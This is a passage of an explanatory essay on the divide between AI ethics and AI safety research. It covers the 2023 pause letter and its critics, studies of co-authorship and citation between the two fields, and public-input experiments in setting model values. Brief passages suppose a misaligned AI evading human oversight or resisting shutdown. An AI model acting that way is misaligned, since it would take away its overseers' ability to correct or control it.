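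The letter's first footnote cites Russell's *Human Compatible*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In that last paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher had warned of the dangers of ever larger language models, and they did not welcome the citation. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reports that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

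Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied jointly on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023). They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" in the letter, which they thought exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They said the letter did not address three harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected longtermism as a dangerous ideology.

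The two texts nevertheless ask for some of the same things.

| Demand | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of models beyond GPT-4 | Yes, for at least six months | No |
| Make it possible to recognise synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Hold companies responsible for harm their systems do | Yes | Yes |
| Keep decisions out of the hands of unelected technology leaders | Yes | Yes, and give the people most affected a say |
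| Track very large computing facilities | Yes | No |
| Pay for technical safety research with public money | Yes | No |
| Disclose training data and model designs | No | Yes |
| Prevent exploitative labour practices | No | Yes |

The charge that the letter ignored present harms was partly unfair, since it mentions propaganda and job losses and asks for watermarks and liability. But the letter presents propaganda and unemployment as harms people might still choose to avoid, and it does not mention the workers who rate and filter AI output. The reply also objected to the question the letter posed. It disputed that AI development had a fixed direction and that people could choose only its speed.

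The extinction statement followed in May. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading researchers. Because the statement made no demands, people could sign without agreeing on a remedy, but critics could also point out that company heads were warning about their own products without promising to change anything.

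Sætra, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, described some members of the AI ethics community as outraged by the attention to existential risk. Critics of the letter and the statement included Gebru, Bender, Safiya Umoja Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji. In June, *Nature* told readers in an editorial headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to that editorial, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

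Civil society groups made similar objections to the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. More than 100 organisations signed a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group. The signatories said the summit had marginalised "communities and workers most affected by AI". They also complained, according to an extract from UNI Global Union, that the event concentrated on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations" that wanted to shape the rules.

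Ekklesia reported that the signatories included the main American, European and international union confederations, which together represent tens of millions of workers. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* complained that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, while working people had no say. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 used the occasion to call on the government to roll back mass surveillance in Britain. In the 1970s, Mike Cooley and his colleagues at Lucas Aerospace had made much the same demand for workers to have a say, but only over the products of their own company.

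### Distraction, power and irreversible loss

The critics' main argument is that attention, money and talent are limited. An hour a minister spends on a machine that might escape human control can't be spent on a system that is already refusing benefits to eligible people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result critics fear as "deferred justice", in which people being harmed now have to wait until researchers have dealt with a speculative danger. The wait could be indefinite because that danger may never pass.

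The critics also argue that if governments believe AI is uniquely dangerous and only a few companies understand it, those companies gain influence over the rules. But a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, and a moratorium or strict liability would cost the same companies a great deal. The argument is therefore stronger against a warning without demands, like the extinction statement, than against the pause letter.

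People who prioritise existential risk reply that extinction is irreversible. An agency can repay a family whose benefits it wrongly stopped, although the family may have lost its home by then. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a misaligned system that evades human oversight and alters the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival.

With about 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths. Machine learning researchers in one survey gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The calculation of expected deaths counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on longtermism, but it uses a probability that nobody can test and assumes that work done now would reduce it. Critics can reasonably ask for evidence of both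 before they accept that helping people harmed by AI today should wait.

Some safety researchers also complain that AI ethics offers remedies too vague to build. An engineer asked to make a model "just" or "inclusive" needs to know what to measure and what to change. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It applies to demands about a model's behaviour, but much less to demands about organisations. A company can publish its training data, and an agency can give claimants a right of appeal, without first defining justice in mathematical terms. The pause letter had a similar weakness, since it called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" without saying what test would establish that.

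People also disagree about which present harms count. A committee of the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* cites this warning but argues that a focus on immediate harms can also fail to describe what AI does to people in poorer countries. It objects that wealthy countries reduce hypothetical future suffering while remaining ignorant of suffering already taking place elsewhere.

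### Testing the distraction claim

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the distraction argument into steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. For this to be true, investment must have risen, talk of extinction must have caused the rise, and the rise must have reduced work on present harms. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They also doubt the last step, since more interest in AI could bring more interest in all its effects.

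Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and some British. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

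Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

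One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the evidence for distraction is inconsistent, which is a fair reading, although five headlines only weakly approximate months of news coverage.

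The experiments cannot show what happens to funding or legislation, because survey respondents can give every risk the highest rating, while foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

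The actions of governments and funders in 2023 give some support to each side. At Bletchley, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. But the executive order on AI that President Biden signed the same week also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group until then. Nobody knows what the foundation or the White House would have done without the extinction statement.

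The critics have a better example in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose final list of compulsory risks kept loss of control but not discrimination. Drafting a short list requires choosing between risks, whereas answering a survey does not. The claim that attention to one risk distracts from another therefore seems most plausible when an institution has to pick a few priorities, and least plausible as an account of what ordinary people worry about.

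### Who writes papers with whom

To measure the split among researchers, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent as mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified each author by applying the same rule to all of that person's papers.

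Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. They also counted the steps between people, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. A safety author and an ethics author were within five steps of each other in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent if the safety and ethics labels had been distributed at random over the same network. They conclude that the divide is structural as well as rhetorical.

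Part of this separation follows from how authors are labelled. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, both become mixed when the paper contains terms from both lists, and the ethics author becomes mixed when it contains only safety terms. Direct co-authors can therefore never have opposite pure labels. Random labels do not have this restriction, so the real network will look more divided than the random one even if nobody avoids anybody. The 83.1 per cent shows that people tend to work with others who use the same vocabulary, but it does not measure how often safety researchers turn down the chance to work with ethics researchers, because working together moves at least one of them into the mixed category.

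The mixed group also includes 51.0 per cent of authors with two or more papers, compared with 27.0 per cent for pure safety and 22.0 per cent for pure ethics. But an author can be labelled mixed without working on both subjects, because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". One fairness paper that describes its testing could put an ethics researcher in the mixed group. The labels may therefore make both the overlap and the gap look larger than they are.

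The distances within each group make the picture less tidy still.

| Pairs of authors within | Safety and safety | Ethics and ethics | Safety and ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author can reach a smaller share of other ethics authors than of safety authors. The average of the two same-group figures is higher than the mixed-pair figure only because safety authors are so closely connected to each other. At seven steps, the difference between that average and the mixed-pair figure could be due to chance. The results fit one dense community and one loose one, with few close ties between them, at least as well as they fit two closed camps.

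Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They counted how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics authors pass through the people with the most co-authors. The table compares the real network with one that keeps the same links but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random, and with another in which each author keeps the same number of links, but to randomly chosen people.

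| Share of connecting chains that pass through | Real network | Random labels | Random links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after the 200 best-connected authors leave | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration remains when the labels are assigned at random, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network and therefore any two groups within it. With the real labels, the share of the top 1 per cent is about five percentage points higher, and that of the top 5 per cent is less than two points higher. These differences are statistically significant but small.

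The claim that the connection is unusually fragile is weaker. Removing the 200 best-connected authors lowers the share that passes through the top 5 per cent by 37 points in the real network, 39 with random labels and 59 with random links. The original abstract said that removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation", but the abstract that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 omits this.

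None of the 12 conferences is devoted to human-computer interaction, Shneiderman's field. The study also excludes preprints and journals. It therefore cannot show whether people who design interfaces work with people who study scalable oversight, as they did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments.

A second study suggests that connections within AI safety also often depend on a few people. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95 per cent of them belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10 per cent had more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group made up over 60 per cent of the top quarter when everyone was ranked by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others. Many in this group had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

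The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and charities exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining independent. If so, AI safety is a coalition and cannot have a single attitude to AI ethics. The students chose their 200 papers by hand from what people in the field regard as essential reading. Commenters objected that this was too few and that the selection left out research from many fellowship programmes. The sample includes no ethics papers for comparison, so the study cannot measure the distance between the fields either.

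### Silence in the papers

Co-authorship does not show whether people read or answer one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers discussed the other field. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from a collection of AI safety publications and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

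| Type of paper | Number |
|---|---:|
| Confrontation: attacks the other field's approach | 32 |
| Coexistence: sets the two fields' concerns side by side | 72 |
| Bridging: discusses differences and works on a shared problem | 59 |
| Disengagement: does neither to any great extent | all the rest, 95.4% |

Open hostility is very rare in research papers, despite the tone of the 2023 quarrel. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be confrontational, at 1.48 per cent compared with 0.34 per cent. Safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two communities, at 2.14 per cent compared with 1.19 per cent. One confrontational argument, from 2022, is that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than many of them do. That objection is much weaker now that agents carry out long tasks by themselves.

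The 95.4 per cent is harder to interpret because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from specialisation. A paper on bias in credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss machines that resist shutdown. The small categories could also easily be somewhat larger or smaller. When people checked 272 of the model's scores, their agreement with it was only moderate at first, and became substantial after they reconsidered cases with the model's reasons in view.

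Some researchers reject the division that all these counts depend on. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that two camps are a poor model of the debate and that describing it that way may help create an us-versus-them conflict. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) keeps the two names but argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. It disputes the idea that the fields compete for a fixed pool of attention, and suggests that they join forces against accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

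The counts cannot refute this view, because each begins by sorting papers into two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assumed a binary division and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research. They also did not study funding, which they think may drive some of the hostility. But even if there are many views about AI, most of these papers do not connect them, since 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field.

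That separation can do harm when a safeguard against one problem makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, which a safety engineer who measures only toxicity would miss. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks and unfamiliar data, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

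The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About 31 per cent of bridging papers and of confrontational papers address moral reasoning, compared with only 10 per cent of disengaged papers. The pattern is similar for reward models, which stand in for human raters. Bridging papers typically start from a safety technique such as reward modelling and discuss whose values it should teach a system. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

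## Public input into what AI models value, from 2023

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how their AI models should behave. Human-centred design has long involved the people a technology affects, and workers at Lucas Aerospace did something similar in the 1970s. The two companies combine this practice with alignment training, which turns the public's answers into rules for a model's behaviour.

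### Anthropic's public constitution

Constitutional AI uses a list of principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic had compiled the constitution for its Claude models itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which about a thousand Americans supplied the principles instead. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that organises public input on AI.

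A survey company recruited 1,002 adults representative of the United States by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also excludes people affected by AI who know little about it, such as a benefit claimant who has never heard of the system that scores the claim.

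Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

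To stop a large group from imposing its views on a small one, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the smaller group that agreed:

score = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

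Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group support a statement. More than 80 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.57. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. No statement could pass unless at least 72 per cent of each group agreed. The method protects only the groups that the software finds. If people with disabilities are spread across both groups, their shared objection to a statement barely affects its score.

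The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged statements that repeated each other and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version emphasised impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

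Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: a public model, whose constitution Americans had written, and a standard model. The models performed almost equally on tests of language and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, though, the public model more often declined to give opinions. As a result, it matched Americans' political views less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum.

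Raters also compared how harmful the answers were. The standard model scored 22 points higher than the public one, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the experiment is good evidence that the constitution changed how the model behaved. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's rules, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how far such a model follows each principle. Participants had also voted on each principle separately, without discussing them or seeing sample answers, and the model had to decide between principles when they conflicted.

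The public model was an experiment, but Anthropic also used one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, in a released product. The company reported in the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, that it had added the principle to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to involve at least 500 people, and the results would not bind the company, "at least for now".

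OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. They ran into many of the difficulties familiar from opinion research. Many found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day. Participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition tools worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

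Another team, Collective Dialogues, found that a few people in every session thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. These people strongly opposed the results of majority voting, so the team looked for proposals with support across political divisions. More than 72 per cent of each political group (Democrats, Republicans and independents) supported every guideline that the American participants produced, including one on vaccine information.

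OpenAI then formed a team to use public input in its own models. In 2025, the team ran a survey related to the Model Spec, the public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each prompt, for between five and 20 prompts, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

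An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This does not mean that 80 per cent of them approved of the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

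Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, includes three of the decisions.

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| State that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
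| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

OpenAI (2025) included the adopted wording in the Model Spec it published on 27 October. The wording allows a model to write a speech in favour of an election candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to change his vote. The change clarified an existing permission, while OpenAI refused or deferred the requests for new ones.

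The effect on ChatGPT is less clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes to the Model Spec but says that released models do not yet fully reflect that document. The 2025 survey led to a new written rule, but the researchers did not test whether a released model behaved differently afterwards.

In *CoVal*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to study the reasons behind people's choices. They asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and invited them to add their own. After cleaning the data, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a shorter list for each prompt, usually of four highly rated criteria that seemed compatible.

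In a new test with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of comparisons, so they predict a group's opinion better than an individual's. GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria on the shorter lists.

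One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the shorter list, the model should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would be unlikely to consider that affirmation neutral, although the researchers had tried to remove conflicting criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

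### A hundred people and three answers

Even a perfectly representative survey doesn't settle how to turn many opinions into one rule. Suppose 100 people rank three ways for a chatbot to deal with a divisive political question: give its own view (X), summarise both sides (Y) or refuse to answer (Z). Fifty-one rank X first, Y second and Z last. The other 49 rank Y first, Z second and X last.

Suppose 51 people prefer X to Y and 49 prefer Y to X. X wins by majority. X also wins if a first place earns two points and a second place one, with 51 × 2 + 49 × 1 = 151 points to Y's 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149. Anthropic's consensus score could give a different result, depending on what people count as agreement. The table treats the 51 and the 49 as the two opinion groups.

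| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | X | 51 people prefer it to Y, and 51 prefer it to Z |
| Points for rank | Y | It has 149 points, X has 102 and Z has 49 |
| Consensus score, if people agree with their top two choices | Y | Everyone in both groups agrees with it |
| Consensus score, if people agree only with their top choice | None | At least one group rejects each option |

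Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that preference training can behave like the points count when people differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's inputs. In the example, suppose raters see every pair of answers equally often. Answer Y beats X in 49 per cent of their comparisons and Z in all of them, so it wins 74.5 per cent overall. X beats each of the others in 51 per cent, so it wins 51 per cent overall. Each overall percentage is the answer's points divided by 200, the most that any answer could earn.

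A reward model that gives each answer a single score will therefore put Y above X. With the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, the best-fitting scores for this example predict that 67 per cent of people prefer Y to X, when only 49 per cent do. A chatbot trained to maximise the score would summarise both sides, even though nobody at the company had chosen to use a points system. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a remedy in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement.

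The points count may well give the better result here, since Y is everyone's first or second choice, whereas X is the last choice of 49 people. But whoever chooses the options in a survey can affect the result of a points count without changing anyone's mind. Without Z on the list, X would beat Y by 51 points to 49. Including Z makes Y the winner, even though everyone prefers Y to Z. In OpenAI's survey, AI models had written the four answers that people ranked. In the later test, Hitzig and colleagues found the crowd's overall ranking by averaging each answer's position, which gives the same order as a points count.

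Social choice theory studies rules for combining individual preferences into a group choice. Its best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the group's choice between X and Y should not depend on how people rank Z.

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and ten others proposed that developers use social choice theory to decide how to train models on conflicting human feedback. Developers would have to decide openly whose opinions to collect, in what form, and by what rule to combine them. For example, they could merge raters' rankings into one before training the reward model. They could then use the theory to check whether their rule rewards people for misreporting their preferences, or gives a different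 result when a near-copy of an option is added.

Russell sees this as filling a gap in his principles, which require a machine to satisfy human preferences but do not specify what it should do when people disagree. The theory cannot establish which voting rule is best, since each lacks some desirable property. It also takes people's rankings as given. Huang and colleagues contrast it with deliberative theories of democracy, in which people weigh one another's arguments and may change their minds before they vote. If opinions shift from day to day, as OpenAI's grant teams found, the timing of a vote and the discussion before it could matter as much as the rule for counting votes.

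### Rights and majority opinion

Most people would accept a vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss politics, but a vote on whether it should help employers discriminate is harder to accept. In one CoVal prompt, a manager thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average rated helping the manager negatively. On a rights-based view, the model should refuse even if they had rated it positively, because a woman's claim to equal treatment doesn't depend on how many people support it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point by calling rights "trumps" over what would benefit or please the majority.

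In its first call for grants, OpenAI asked what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether the answers should change with the user's location or culture. If each country voted on its own answers, a gay teenager in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality would have the most to lose.

Anthropic's standard constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public mostly wrote its principles from scratch. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the standard model, so equal treatment did not suffer in that experiment. But equal treatment depended on the participants' support.

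In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to unforeseen cases, and asks whose values should guide them when the rules allow more than one answer. Under Anthropic's method, either opinion group could block a statement, so the majority did not make that choice alone. But this power does little for people who need a protection that others do not want. For example, a principle protecting a small religious minority would fail if 30 per cent of one opinion group did not agree with it.

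One solution is to hold votes only within limits that rights have already set. OpenAI's grants covered rules "within the bounds defined by the law", and the company says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the higher levels of the Model Spec. That protects some rules from a temporary majority, but OpenAI decides which rules they are, and ChatGPT's users cannot replace its reviewers the way citizens can vote out the legislators who define their legal rights.

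### Participation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs. The bottom rung is manipulation. The fourth is consultation, where people can speak but officials can ignore them. On the top three rungs, people share in the decision or make it themselves.

In its 2025 survey, OpenAI consulted participants for their opinions, but its staff made the decisions and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more power, but over a smaller matter. Their statements and votes supplied the content of a constitution, although the researchers chose the method and the company decided whether to use the constitution in a product.

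Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation gains legitimacy from public involvement but keeps all the power. OpenAI listed this among the risks when it launched its grants, and VentureBeat raised the same suspicion in the headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not give the public a say in how a company is run, and that it could distract from that question. Participants could ask for a friendlier chatbot, but had no vote on how much to pay the people who rate its answers or on whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model.

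Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives partly because of the company's claims about Constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated. They also examined 94 influential papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a substitute.

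Smart and colleagues also warn that replacing human raters with AI models may close off ways for people to contest the values in a system. OpenAI has a similar worry about an automated process it tested, in which AI models found disagreements, proposed new rules and checked whether the rules improved the match with people's rankings. The process could handle far more participants than a human researcher could, but OpenAI accepts that people may find the result hard to interpret and therefore less legitimate. In one case, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this.

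The criticism that public input gives companies legitimacy without giving participants power applies more to OpenAI's survey than to Anthropic's experiment, but neither exercise was only for show. Both companies released their data, so outsiders can look for opinions that the final rules left out. The disability principle in Claude's constitution is a small but real result of public input. To answer the critics more fully, a company could promise in advance to adopt proposals that reach a certain level of support, or to explain publicly why it rejected them. It could also ask participants to approve the final wording and let an outside body test whether the released model follows it.

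### One field or two-way adaptation

To Gilbert (2024), a human-computer interaction researcher, such projects suggest that alignment needs no separate name. In *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert argues that alignment is a type of human-centred computing, a field that has spent more than 40 years trying to fit technology to people. Its researchers have long asked which people a system is for, how to find out what they want, how stable those wants are, and whether those people can help design it. Gilbert thinks alignment researchers should use what the field has learned instead of reinventing it under new names.

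Collective Constitutional AI supports this argument. Its keywords include both "human-centered AI" and "AI alignment", and Huang and colleagues presented it at a conference that Gilbert counts as part of human-centred computing. Many of the problems they met, such as unrepresentative samples and badly worded statements, are familiar to researchers in the older field.

But Gilbert limits the claim to the "sensible" kind of alignment, which tries to make AI respect people's intentions and values, and dismisses the strand that grew up among people concerned with artificial general intelligence. This leaves out much of human-compatible AI, including the question of why a capable machine would let people switch it off. A well-run public vote on a shutdown rule would not make a model obey it. Gilbert also offers a tongue-in-cheek equation in which an aligned system minimises a loss added up over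 everything people want. The ranking example shows how much such a sum can conceal, because people have to agree on how to add the losses before they can minimise the total.

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) keep the word "alignment" but widen its meaning. They reviewed more than 400 papers from human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, and concluded that researchers too often treat alignment as a one-way process with a fixed target. In their two-way alternative, developers align AI with people by building human values into its training and letting users adjust it, while people align themselves with AI by learning to understand, criticise and work with it, and to adapt to the changes it brings. Unlike Gilbert, they include scalable oversight and existential risk among the challenges of alignment.

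McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that must balance the conflicting demands of different groups. On either account, a single survey cannot settle a model's values. Using the model may change people's opinions, so a company would have to ask again and find out why any opinions had changed.

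Whether "aligning humans to AI" conflicts with human-centred design, which is supposed to fit machines to people, depends on who adapts and whether they have a choice. A caseworker who learns that a benefit score is unreliable for self-employed people has adapted in a way that gives her more control over the system. A claimant who learns to leave true but unusual details out of a form, because they trigger an investigation, has adapted too. Shen and colleagues include criticism of AI in their definition, which would cover the caseworker's scepticism. If the agency surveyed only claimants who had learned to avoid investigation, it might find them satisfied and conclude that the system reflected their values.

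## Shared institutions and demands for human control, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI asked members of the public how a chatbot should answer, but not whether the companies should build a more powerful one. Campaigners, unions and researchers have taken up that larger question. Since 2023, some people from opposite sides of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety have written reports and signed statements together. Nearly all of these texts call for human control, which can mean that a user controls a tool, a company controls its model, or the public controls its own future. One kind of control does not guarantee another.

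### A scientific report and a new association

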